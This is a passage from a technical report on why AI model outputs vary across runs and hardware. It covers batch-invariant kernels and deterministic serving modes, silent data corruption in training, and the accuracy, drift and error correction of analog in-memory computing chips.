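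These settings varied more than they normally would on one server. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, its final answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that batch size also affects image generators, for which it identifies no tested remedy.

### Fixing the order and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case is attention, the operation in which a language model combines information from all earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens among the cores in four equal parts at one batch size and two at another. A batch-invariant kernel can fix the part size at 256 tokens, which always gives three full parts and one of 232 tokens. When Thinking Machines repeated the Feynman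 test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Fixed kernels are slower because no single division of the work suits every batch. With small batches, some cores may sit idle, and with large ones, the kernel may split sums unnecessarily. Thinking Machines reported that its matrix multiplication was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library. In a different test, Gond and colleagues measured a 63 percent loss of speed for Thinking Machines' kernels, so the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and the size of the matrices.

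vLLM and SGLang, the two most widely used open serving programs, now have deterministic modes based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode. Later researchers found that the modes add substantial computational overhead and looked for methods with less overhead.

Gond and colleagues let the server produce tokens with its fast kernels, then check them in groups of fixed size so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If a token fails, the server goes back to the last good one and continues from there. Users who want repeatable answers see only checked tokens. Other requests skip the check, so the overhead depends on how many users want repeatability. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by checking only where the top tokens are nearly tied. It sets the threshold for a near-tie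 using test problems, which seems to make its guarantee statistical rather than strict.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always give them a batch of the same size. Their system processes each user's prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works because most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch of a given size alike. It suits a busy server, but with one active request and more than 64 places, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels. The researchers prove that answers cannot depend on other requests if the kernels behave as assumed. Their test of this was fairly short, with 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer, whereas the Feynman answers did not diverge until token 103.

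Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that switching between them makes results depend on the batch. Their software analyses the program that selects the kernels, finds the few values that depend on the batch, and fixes them before the server starts. The server stops with an error if it receives a request that the fixed settings cannot handle.

The researchers tested their own methods on different models and machines, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

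| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with the standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines | 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests; 42 with a better attention kernel |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74 percent fewer tokens per second |
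| Checking and redoing tokens | Gond and colleagues | About 2 percent fewer tokens per second when 1 request in 11 needs it |
| Batches of fixed size | Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one step (88.4 with batch-invariant kernels) |
| Fixed choice of kernels | Xin and colleagues | 4 to 17 percent more time per token |

Xin and colleagues also measured the built-in modes, which took between 1.6 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones. If their result for their own method holds up elsewhere, most of that slowdown came from how engineers fixed the order rather than from fixing it at all. The Chinese developer DeepSeek similarly claims minimal loss of speed for the batch-invariant training and inference kernels described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). There are also general libraries of reproducible operations, such as RepDL, which covers training as well.

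Higher precision reduces the variation without fixing the order. In FP32, only 2.2 percent of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed between settings. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication. This used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed. The method would suit a researcher who wants stable test scores better than an investigator who has to reproduce one answer.

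Integer arithmetic removes the problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 products, more than most layers need for one sum. The network must also do its additions in integers. The models with random results in Cankaya's tests had integer weights, but the chip converted them to floating-point numbers before adding. Functions such as the exponential also need an integer approximation, which can reduce accuracy. The overheads in the table are all for floating-point systems, so they don't measure the speed of an integer-only network.

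### The same answer on another machine

These guarantees mostly apply to one configuration. Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only if the weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs stay the same. A bank that replaces its GPUs or updates its software may therefore get different answers from the same model, even in a deterministic mode.

An operator can deal with this by recording the batch size for every step, as Cankaya recommends. This adds one whole number per step to a log that already lists the hardware and software. Someone with the same type of GPU can then reproduce the result exactly without special kernels, if no kernel uses atomic adds. These records could make the logs that the EU's AI Act requires much more useful to investigators and help outsiders check a developer's claims.

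Repeating a computation exactly may not require the original type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It includes a 4-gigabyte table of one GPU function's output for every possible 32-bit input. The program correctly predicted every bit of a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Somebody first had to work out each GPU's rounding rules, which was possible because the rules are fixed. An analog chip's read noise follows no fixed rule, so no program could predict each reading.

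### Training from the same seed

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the examples. Engineers can set a seed, a number from which the software generates the same sequence every time. Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of atomic adds, which training uses more often than inference does. A common kernel for calculating attention's share of the weight changes uses atomic adds, and one version that avoids them needs 40 percent more arithmetic.

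Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to rounding differences. In this training, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good answers more probable. Usually one program writes the answers and another recalculates each token's probability, and the two add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. With standard settings, Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens, depending on the setup.

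Thinking Machines compared three training runs that differed in how they handled this mismatch. In the run that ignored it, the model's scores collapsed partway through. The run with a statistical correction and the run in which both programs agreed to the last bit both went smoothly. Xin and colleagues also saw a standard run collapse while a run with exact agreement remained stable. These were single runs, so they do not show how often training collapses, and exact agreement is not the only solution, since the statistical correction also worked. But the runs do show that rounding differences can affect training as well as the wording of an answer.

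### Processors that return wrong values

All the differences described so far come from chips that work as designed. A defective chip can return a wrong number without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The defect may appear only at certain temperatures, under heavy load, or after months of use.

Large operators regularly encounter silent data corruption. Meta attributed 6 unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini (figures cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). If all of Meta's roughly 16,000 GPUs ran throughout, this is one event per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 400 years of operation for a single GPU. That rate would be well within the limit for the lowest safety level of IEC 61508, but it includes only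 the corruption that somebody noticed and traced.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests and paired them with 15 healthy ones. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation and confirmed that all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference on a faulty machine had to be corruption. They then trained identical models on both machines of each pair.

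In one test of individual calculations, three of the faulty machines made no errors, while the worst got about 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation wrong. Some of the wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small, and the errors came in bursts. But the effect on any single training step was small. Even on the worst machine, the errors changed the gradient (the list of directions and amounts by which training adjusts the weights) by at most 5.1 percent of its size.

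Over many steps, the weights on faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, although the training loss, which engineers watch for signs of trouble, stayed almost normal. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then its weights began to drift quickly. The weights on most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. This suggests that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, as an ordinary rounding difference presumably could too, and that the distance from the correct weights then grows by itself.

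A hardware fault during training can change a model's answers without making it much less accurate. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice mathematics questions. The version from one faulty machine disagreed with the healthy version on 42 percent of the questions, but their accuracy was nearly the same, at 36.8 and 37.2 percent. Changing the seed on a healthy machine caused more disagreement, 57 percent. On a reading comprehension task, however, corruption caused a jump in the loss near the end of training, and the model's accuracy was zero instead of 91 percent.

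The study shows how defective machines can behave, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected machines that had already failed a test. Some of these machines had passed earlier tests and become faulty after use in training, so testing a machine once is not enough. Frequent checks can also hide a fault. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared every intermediate result, but made them at every step when they compared results less often, probably because the comparisons reduced the load on the chip.

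Checksums, which test a matrix multiplication by comparing row or column totals, did not detect the corruption reliably. Ma and colleagues recommend recalculation instead. A spare machine could repeat one worker's share of each training step and compare the results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes a method that requires less computation because it repeats only the training steps with suspicious weight updates. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Because the method checks for harmful updates, it may miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues observed.

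Repeating a calculation on a second machine works best as a check when healthy machines agree exactly. If rounding also made their results differ, engineers would have to ignore small differences and would miss small corruptions. Deterministic software removes this variation, which makes faulty hardware easier to find. However, comparing two machines cannot reveal a fault they share, such as a bug in a kernel or a mistake the network learned in training, because both will repeat it exactly.

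## Measurements of accuracy and repeatability on analog chips

Two digital chips of the same type can produce results that are identical to the last bit if an operator fixes the software and the batch size. Analog chips have no setting that achieves this, so engineers measure the size of the errors and try to build networks that tolerate them. Most recent accuracy figures for large networks come from simulations with noise modelled on measured devices, and only a few come from actual chips.

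### Six sources of error

An analog chip can get a weighted sum wrong for six main reasons. Running the same input many times and averaging the results only helps with errors that change at random between readings.

| Source of error | On one chip | Between chips | Does averaging readings remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Fixed until the next write | Differs | No |
| Read noise | Random in every reading | Differs | Yes, if the readings are independent |
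| Drift | Changes slowly | Differs from device to device | No |
| Temperature | Changes with the surroundings | Differs | No |
| Wire resistance | Fixed for a given input | Similar for the same design and weights | No |
| Converter limits | Rounding and clipping are fixed | Offset and slope differ | Mostly not |

Many analog chips use phase-change memory. Each device contains a small amount of material that conducts well where it is crystalline and poorly where it is disordered, and electrical pulses change how much of it is crystalline. To write a weight, the chip applies a pulse, reads the device and tries again if the conductance is too far from the target. Some error remains when this loop stops. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 99 percent of the weights on the IBM chips tested were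 off by less than 20 percent of the largest weight. In a network with 45 million weights, the other 1 percent is about 450,000 weights.

If every reading contains the same programming error $p$ and its own read noise $r_i$, the average of $n$ readings is off by

$$p + \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}.$$

If the noise is independent between readings and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the second term has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging 100 readings therefore reduces the noise tenfold but does not change $p$. In the two-weight example from the first section, the chip's readings scattered around 0.278 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so about one in five fell below the threshold of 0.27 and gave the correct answer, no. An average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it is practically always above 0.27. Averaging makes this chip much more repeatable,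 but the answer it repeats is yes, which is wrong.

Read noise in real devices is partly correlated from one reading to the next. IBM's *Inference and PCM Statistical Model* describes a noise simulator based on measurements of 1 million phase-change devices. The simulator includes slow fluctuations and telegraph noise, in which a device jumps back and forth between two conductances. One reading takes 250 nanoseconds in this model, so 100 consecutive readings take 25 microseconds. If a device stays in one state for longer than that, all 100 readings contain the same error, and averaging helps less than the formula predicts.

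The disordered material also settles over time, which lowers the conductance. The usual model of this drift is

$$g(t) = g_0 \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu},$$

where $g_0$ is the conductance at a time $t_0$ shortly after writing and the exponent $\nu$ varies between devices. If $\nu$ is 0.05, the conductance falls by about 11 percent each time the age of the weight grows tenfold, so it falls by the same proportion from hour 1 to hour 10 as from day 10 to day 100. Phase-change memory typically keeps its data for ten years at room temperature, according to IBM, but a digital bit only has to remain recognisable as high or low. An analog weight is already wrong when its conductance has changed by a few percent.

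A chip can compensate for the average drift by reading the total current of some of its columns, comparing it with the total just after writing, and rescaling all its outputs by the ratio. This does not correct for differences in drift between devices. Suppose two devices start with the same conductance and have drift exponents of 0.04 and 0.06. Once their age has grown a thousandfold, they retain 76 and 66 percent of that conductance. After rescaling, the first is about 7 percent too high and the second about 7 percent too low.

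Temperature changes conductances too. Klein (2025) notes in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* that the imperfections of analog hardware vary between devices and change with temperature. Averaging repeated readings does not remove the shift if they were all taken at the same temperature, because they all contain it.

Wire resistance causes an error that depends on the input. A column that carries 100 microamperes through 100 ohms of wire loses 10 millivolts, which is 5 percent of a 200-millivolt read voltage. The current depends on all the active inputs, so a weight can act at nearly full strength for one input and be too weak for another. Wire resistance caused the most significant circuit error in the simulations reported in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025).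 The error is predictable, and the paper's simplified model reproduces it without a slow circuit simulation. Ambrogio and colleagues used wide wires, which kept wire resistance from being critical.

Converters round their values and clip any that are out of range. A 6-bit converter covering −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.03. If one output in a thousand reaches 4, the designer can either widen the range, which makes the steps four times as large for every output, or let the converter record that output as 1. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) states that finding the best range for each input during operation would use too much energy, so chips use fixed ranges. Averaging can recover some of the detail lost to rounding if read noise is about as large as a converter step, but it cannot restore clipped values. Engineers can measure and correct each converter's offset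 and slope.

Klein found that arithmetic on analog hardware is generally not associative, so the result depends on how the numbers are grouped. For example, if a circuit clips everything above 1 to 1, then (0.8 + 0.6) − 0.6 gives 0.4, while 0.8 + (0.6 − 0.6) gives 0.8. Floating-point rounding has a similar effect on digital chips, though another machine can reproduce that rounding exactly.

### Speech recognition on IBM's chips

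The 2023 IBM chip holds 35 million phase-change devices in 34 crossbars. Ambrogio and colleagues first used it to sort recordings into 12 keyword classes. The network has three layers and, judging by the layer sizes, occupied about 3 million devices. The chip classified 86.14 percent of the recordings correctly, compared with 86.75 percent for the software version. The team had trained this network with added noise. They also stored a second copy of every weight with its sign reversed, then ran each input through the first copy and the sign-reversed input through the second. Both copies give the same product, so fixed imbalances in the circuits that collect the current cancel out.

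Their second test was speech transcription, using a network with 45 million weights stored in more than 140 million devices across five chips. They loaded the published weights without retraining. In software, the network had a word error rate of 7.452 percent on 2,513 recordings. On the chips, the rate was 9.475 percent soon after they wrote the weights and 9.894 percent more than a week later, without recalibration.

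Each layer was accurate enough when it ran on a chip and everything else ran in software. The benchmark required 99 percent of the software's accuracy for a network to count as equivalent to software, which allows a word error rate of up to 8.378 percent. With all the layers on chips, the network's error rate exceeded this limit, and by more than the engineers expected from the single-layer results. Errors in the early layers pass through all the later ones, so deeper networks may need more accurate hardware.

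The engineers reduced the errors in the first layer by spreading its weights over more rows. They multiplied the inputs by a fixed random matrix and the weights by its pseudoinverse, which leaves the result the same in exact arithmetic but uses more devices in each sum. With $N$ rows, the signal grows as $N$, but independent noise grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. Unlike repeated readings, this also averages out programming errors, because each device has a different error. The word error rate fell to 9.258 percent, which is 24 percent more word errors than the software made. Ambrogio and colleagues describe this result as 98.1 percent of the software's accuracy.

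The engineers ran the final layer in software because it was especially sensitive to errors, and they also used software for the operations between layers. They had only one chip connected at a time, so they ran all the recordings through the first chip, saved its outputs, swapped in the second chip and continued. They therefore relied on simulated digital circuits to estimate that a complete system would process 14 times as many recordings per unit of energy as the best published digital result.

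### Floating-gate weights after 60 days

Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, followed analog weights for longer. They used floating-gate memory, which stores a weight as electric charge on an isolated part of a transistor. The charge slowly leaks, which raises the current in their design. The researchers set cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamperes, kept them at room temperature, and measured them after 10, 30 and 60 days. They then fitted a statistical model to these chip measurements and used it to estimate the accuracy of two image classifiers in simulation.

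The model divides the leakage into an average part and a random part:

$$\log_{10} I = m \log_{10} I_0 + q + \chi.$$

Here $I_0$ is the current just after writing, $m$ and $q$ describe the average change at a given age, and $\chi$ is a random number for each cell. Lowering the read voltage compensates for most of the average change. For the rest, the researchers recalibrated the networks' batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers using a mean and a spread recorded during training. They measured both again by running sample images through the network with its aged weights.

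The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. In software, the first network reached 93.7 percent on a task with 10 categories, and the second reached 82.1 percent on a task with 100.

| Days since writing | 10 categories, recalibration only | 10 categories, both corrections | 100 categories, recalibration only | 100 categories, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
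| 30 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 91.4 | 45.9 | 78.3 |

Brazzini and colleagues call the accuracy after 60 days "extremely close to the baseline". This is true of the first network, but the second made about a fifth more mistakes than in software, and its accuracy was still falling at the last measurement. The corrections also change the values that determine an answer, so an operator would have to log the read voltage and the recalibrated means and spreads.

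### Training with added noise

Hardware-aware training prepares a network for analog errors by simulating them while it learns. In the version that Büchel and colleagues use, the software adds random noise to every weight before it processes a batch of examples:

$$\tilde{w} = w + \gamma\, w_{\max}\, \tau,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in the column and $\tau$ is a new random number from a standard normal distribution. They found that a $\gamma$ of 0.02 to 0.03 worked best. If the largest weight is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.02, a typical weight error is 0.01, the same size as the errors that reversed the decision in the two-weight example. The software then adjusts the original weights, without the noise, and draws new noise for the next batch.

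Because the noise keeps changing, the network has to find weights that still work when all of them are slightly off, rather than learn to cancel one particular pattern of errors. Training with rounded weights does not have this effect, since the rounding is always the same and the network adapts to it. Büchel and colleagues found that networks trained only with rounding did not tolerate analog noise well enough.

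Unlike a network that learned on one particular chip, a noise-trained network has a reference model that engineers can load onto any chip of the same type. But this model is new, and its answers may differ from the original's even on a digital computer, so safety tests of the original do not automatically apply to it.

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these methods on small networks. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier analog studies of language models used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Büchel and colleagues worked with two models of about this size, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They did not have the original training data, so they had each model generate text and trained a noisy copy to match the original's token probabilities. Accuracy kept improving up to about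 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the number used in the models' original training. In simulations with noise taken from real hardware, the retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Those digital versions are heavily compressed, so matching them is a lower standard than matching the accuracy of the original models.

Noise training depends on how closely the simulated errors match the real ones. Klein compared several ways of making networks robust and found noise training the most effective, but only if the noise in use resembled the noise in training. Changing temperatures make this match hard to maintain, so Klein also varied the strength of the noise during training. Luquin and colleagues simulated two older language models, BERT and ALBERT, and found that training with simple random noise prepared them well for read noise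 and converter rounding but less well for wire resistance. This is plausible because the error from wire resistance, unlike random noise, changes with the input and affects many products at once.

Retraining a whole language model is expensive. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and train a small set of additional weights. For example, they can adjust the output of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by adding the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain less than 1 percent as many numbers. The additional weights are also stored on analog devices with a limited number of levels, and a training step may be too small to reach the next level. The method therefore adds up small steps until they are large enough to write. Li and colleagues report improvements under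 noisy conditions for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

In an ordinary language model, an analog error that changes one token can alter the rest of the answer, as it can on digital hardware. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models as an alternative. These models start with a masked text and refine it over several rounds, so an early error need not stay in the context. In simulations with noise measured on real chips, more rounds narrowed the gap between noisy and noise-free results, but each extra round takes time.

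### Rotating the weights instead of retraining

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, keep the network's function exactly the same and change only the numbers that the chip has to handle. They begin by subtracting the average input, whose contribution to each sum they can calculate digitally in advance. They then rotate the inputs and weights. For a layer with weights $W$, input $x$ and average input $\mu$,

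$$Wx = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\big(R_{\text{out}} W R_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big)\big(R_{\text{in}}(x-\mu)\big) + W\mu.$$

The analog array stores the matrix in the first pair of brackets, and digital circuits compute the rest. The rotations $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ cancel, so in exact arithmetic the answer does not change.

The rotations help because they spread out large values. Suppose an output has the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0. A rotation can turn these into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the weighted sum stays the same if the inputs are rotated in the same way. The chip can then use its whole conductance range for weights up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the same error in conductance causes half as large an error in the weight. Rotating the outputs also removes peaks that would require the converters to use larger steps.

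All the results are simulated, for arrays of 512 by 512 devices. The image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5 percent accuracy in digital form to 37.4 percent on resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after writing. The new method brought it back to 82.9 percent. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 74.4 percent to 27.0 percent, which is close to guessing, and recovered to 72.2 percent with the method. The method added less than 1 percent to the number of operations. Over five days without rewriting, the vision models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, though a small language model lost more.

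Karfakis and Gupta also compared their method with published results for noise training, reproducing the settings of those studies. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Network and simulated memory | Unmodified | Trained with noise | Rotated, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, phase-change | 61.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50, resistive | 58.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-18, phase-change | 56.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
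| ResNet-18, resistive | 44.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

The two methods work about equally well for image classifiers, but noise training is slightly better for language models. The rotation method has an advantage for a provider that has already tested a digital model, because it leaves the reference model unchanged. Any difference in the chip's answers must then come from the hardware or from rounding, not from new training. The simulated gains remain uncertain until someone tests them on real chips, especially because the simulations do not include every error. Büchel and colleagues, for example, list temperature and wire resistance among the errors of real hardware.

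### The average chip and the worst chip

The rotation method also makes the simulated results more consistent. For ResNet-18 on resistive memory, the standard deviation of the accuracy over three random runs fell from 3.3 points to 0.2, but three runs are too few to learn much about rare failures.

Zheyu Yan and colleagues looked for such failures directly in 2022, and Qin and colleagues summarise their work. Instead of drawing weight errors at random, they treat the errors as unknowns and solve an optimisation problem:

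$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \big|\{(x,t) \in D : f(W+\Delta W,\, x) = t\}\big|.$$

Here $D$ is a set of test inputs $x$ with correct answers $t$, and $f$ is the network. The search changes the weight errors $\Delta W$ to minimize the number of correct answers, while keeping the errors within the limit that the chip's write-and-check loop enforces. This search found the combinations described in the first section, which made nearly every answer wrong and did not appear in 100,000 random samples.

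Random sampling can miss harmful combinations of weight errors. Suppose a failure requires 100 particular weight errors to have specific signs. If the signs are independent, the probability is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, which is too small to matter in practice. But drift and temperature can push many weights on a real chip in the same direction, which might make some harmful combinations much more likely. Random sampling with independent errors would not reveal this, however many samples it used.

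Yan and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, SWIM, is used when the weights are written to the chip. Checking and correcting every device takes a lot of time and energy, so SWIM estimates how much an error in each weight would increase the network's loss (its measure of error in training) and checks the most sensitive weights first. It stops when the network reaches the required accuracy. Checking the largest weights first, or going through the layers in order, works less reliably because neither a weight's size nor its layer is a good guide to how much damage an error does.

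The second remedy, TRICE, is a form of noise training that aims to improve the weaker chips rather than the average one. Its target is the accuracy that all but the worst $k$ percent of chips reach. With $k = 1$, 99 chips in 100 do at least this well. TRICE trains with right-censored noise, replacing every random value above a chosen limit with the limit itself. According to Qin and colleagues, extreme values otherwise dominate the training without improving the weaker chips much. They say that TRICE consistently improves the target accuracy and that SWIM significantly improves reliability, but their summary gives no figures for either.

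Neither remedy guarantees a minimum accuracy for the worst chip. If a company makes 10,000 chips, the accuracy of 100 of them can be any amount below the 1st percentile. A short factory test would catch a chip that gets nearly everything wrong, but it could easily miss one that fails only on a few kinds of input, such as one accent in a speech recogniser, because its average accuracy would look normal.

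### Gaps in the published measurements

Studies of analog accuracy provide little evidence about how chips differ. Ambrogio and colleagues used five chips for speech transcription, but each held different layers, so the results cannot show whether two chips with the same weights agree. They also selected high-yield dies before packaging, so their results may be better than a typical chip's. Brazzini and colleagues do not state how many cells or chips they measured. Büchel and colleagues simulated their networks. Karfakis and Gupta also used simulation, but they cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a small language model, on a physical analog chip.

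These studies also report accuracy rather than agreement between individual outputs. In the keyword test, the chip was wrong on 13.86 percent of the recordings and the software on 13.25 percent. They may have disagreed on as little as 0.61 percent of the recordings if they mostly made the same mistakes, or on about 27 percent if they never made a mistake on the same recording. Two chips that both scored 86.14 percent could give the same answer every time or different answers on more than a quarter of the recordings. Researchers could measure agreement by counting matching answers, since they already need to collect every answer to calculate accuracy.

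Ambrogio and colleagues ran the same 2,513 recordings twice, more than a week apart, and reported that the word error rate rose by 0.4 points. They did not report how many transcripts changed, a count that would measure repeatability.

The longest test among these studies lasted 60 days, while a medical device or an industrial controller may have to work for years. Drift in phase-change memory slows over time, which makes long-term predictions less worrying, but they are still untested. Operators can restore drifted weights by rewriting them. However, phase-change devices wear out after a limited number of writes, and each write introduces new programming errors. A chip may therefore produce different outputs after maintenance even if its average accuracy is unchanged.

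## Error correction for imprecise hardware

Training with noise makes a network more tolerant of errors, but engineers can also try to remove the errors. John von Neumann published the classic method in 1956. His circuits compute everything several times and take a majority vote, so they nearly always give the right answer even though each part occasionally fails.

Suppose three units compute the same bit, each is wrong with probability 0.01, and a voter circuit outputs the majority value. The output is wrong if two or three units fail, which has probability

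$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

Tripling the hardware therefore makes errors more than 30 times rarer. This assumes that the voter never fails and that the units fail independently. If one failure in ten affects all three units at once, for example because the chip overheats, the probability of an error rises to about 0.0012.

A voter that also fails with probability 0.01 makes the output wrong about 1.03 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than a single unit. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each bit on a bundle of wires and use many voters side by side, so that later voters correct the mistakes of earlier ones. If a fraction $\eta$ of the wires is wrong and each voter fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the fraction after another round of voting is about

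$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction of wires carrying the wrong value settles at about 1.03 percent no matter how many rounds follow, so most wires still carry the right value. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1/6, repeated voting drives the fraction towards one half and the bit is lost. This limit is called a fault-tolerance threshold.

### Magnitudes have no majority

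Three analog chips loaded with the two-weight network from the first section might output 0.278, 0.262 and 0.242, when the exact sum is 0.26. No two outputs match, so there is no majority. Taking the middle value protects against one badly wrong chip, and the average, 0.2607, is close to the exact sum, but both still contain an error that later circuits cannot detect. The chips' final decisions are yes, no and no, and a majority vote can settle these because there are only two possible answers, but most of the sums inside a network are not yes-or-no decisions.

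Averaging also reduces error more slowly than voting as copies are added. With nine copies of a bit, each wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases, because at least five copies have to be wrong at once. The average of nine magnitudes is only three times as accurate as one of them.

### Checksum columns

Matrix multiplication allows a check that takes less computation than doing everything three times. The designer adds a checksum column to the crossbar, in which each weight is the sum of the other weights in the same row. The output of this column should then equal the sum of the other outputs.

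For example, let the inputs be 1.0 and 0.8. The first column has the weights 0.5 and −0.3 and the second has 0.2 and 0.4, so the checksum column has 0.7 and 0.1. The outputs are 0.26, 0.52 and 0.78. If a fault raises the first output to 0.36, the two ordinary outputs add up to 0.88, and the difference of 0.10 from the checksum output reveals the fault.

A second check column can locate the faulty output. It adds the first column's weights to twice the second column's weights, so its output should equal the first output plus twice the second. A fault of 0.10 in the first output causes a mismatch of 0.10 in both check columns, while the same fault in the second output causes a mismatch of 0.20 in the second check column. The chip can then subtract 0.10 from the faulty output.

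Unlike digital integers, analog outputs do not match their checksum exactly, even when the hardware has no fault. If each reading can be off by 0.01, the sum of 100 columns can differ from the checksum by 1.01, so the alarm must tolerate differences up to that size. A fault of about 2 could then go undetected if the small errors partly cancelled it.

The information theorist Ron Roth developed analog error-correcting codes for this situation. These codes tolerate small errors, which every output may have, and locate large ones, such as the error from a short-circuited device. With more check columns and well-chosen multipliers, a code can reliably locate smaller faults. The codes do not remove the small errors, so they help with broken devices but not with ordinary noise.

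### Several devices for one weight

A designer can reduce small errors by storing each weight on several devices. *Programming memristor arrays with arbitrarily high precision for analog computing* (Song et al., 2024) demonstrates this with memristors, devices whose resistance depends on earlier electrical pulses. Each additional memristor corrects the programming errors of the ones before it.

Suppose a weight should be 0.5, but the first device ends up at 0.51. The circuit scales the second device's current by one tenth, so its target is −0.1 to cancel the error. If it ends up at −0.09, the total is 0.501. The circuit scales the third device's current by one hundredth, so its target is also −0.1. If it also ends up at −0.09, the total is 0.5001. In this example, each additional device makes the error ten times smaller.

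Song and colleagues used the method to solve differential equations with an error below $10^{-15}$, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *Increasing precision of large vector-matrix multiplication by in-memory computation* (2024). That is roughly the precision of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Standard commercial foundries made the chips. TetraMem, the company behind the chips, also helped fund the research, according to the engineering school USC Viterbi (2024).

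The method works for errors that stay the same after writing. If the first device later drifts by 0.001, the total is off by 0.001 however many devices follow it. Read noise in the first device also carries over fully into the total, unless the chip averages it out.

Bit-slicing is a more robust way to use several devices, because it stores a weight as digits. With three bits per device, a matrix $A$ becomes

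$$A = A_0 + 2^{-3}A_1 + 2^{-6}A_2 + \cdots,$$

where every entry of every slice is a whole number from 0 to 7. The chip multiplies the input by each slice separately, and digital circuits shift the results into place and add them. If the input also arrives one bit at a time, every correct column sum is a whole number. The converter can then round a reading of 9.3 to 9 and remove the error completely.

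Rounding gives the correct sum only while the total error in a column stays below half a step. Suppose each device is typically off by 0.05 of a step, independently of the others. With four active rows, the typical error of the sum is 0.1, and rounding fails less than once in a million readings. With 64 active rows, the typical error is 0.4, and about one reading in five rounds to the wrong number. Exact results therefore require using few rows at a time or very accurate devices.

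### A rough solver with an exact check

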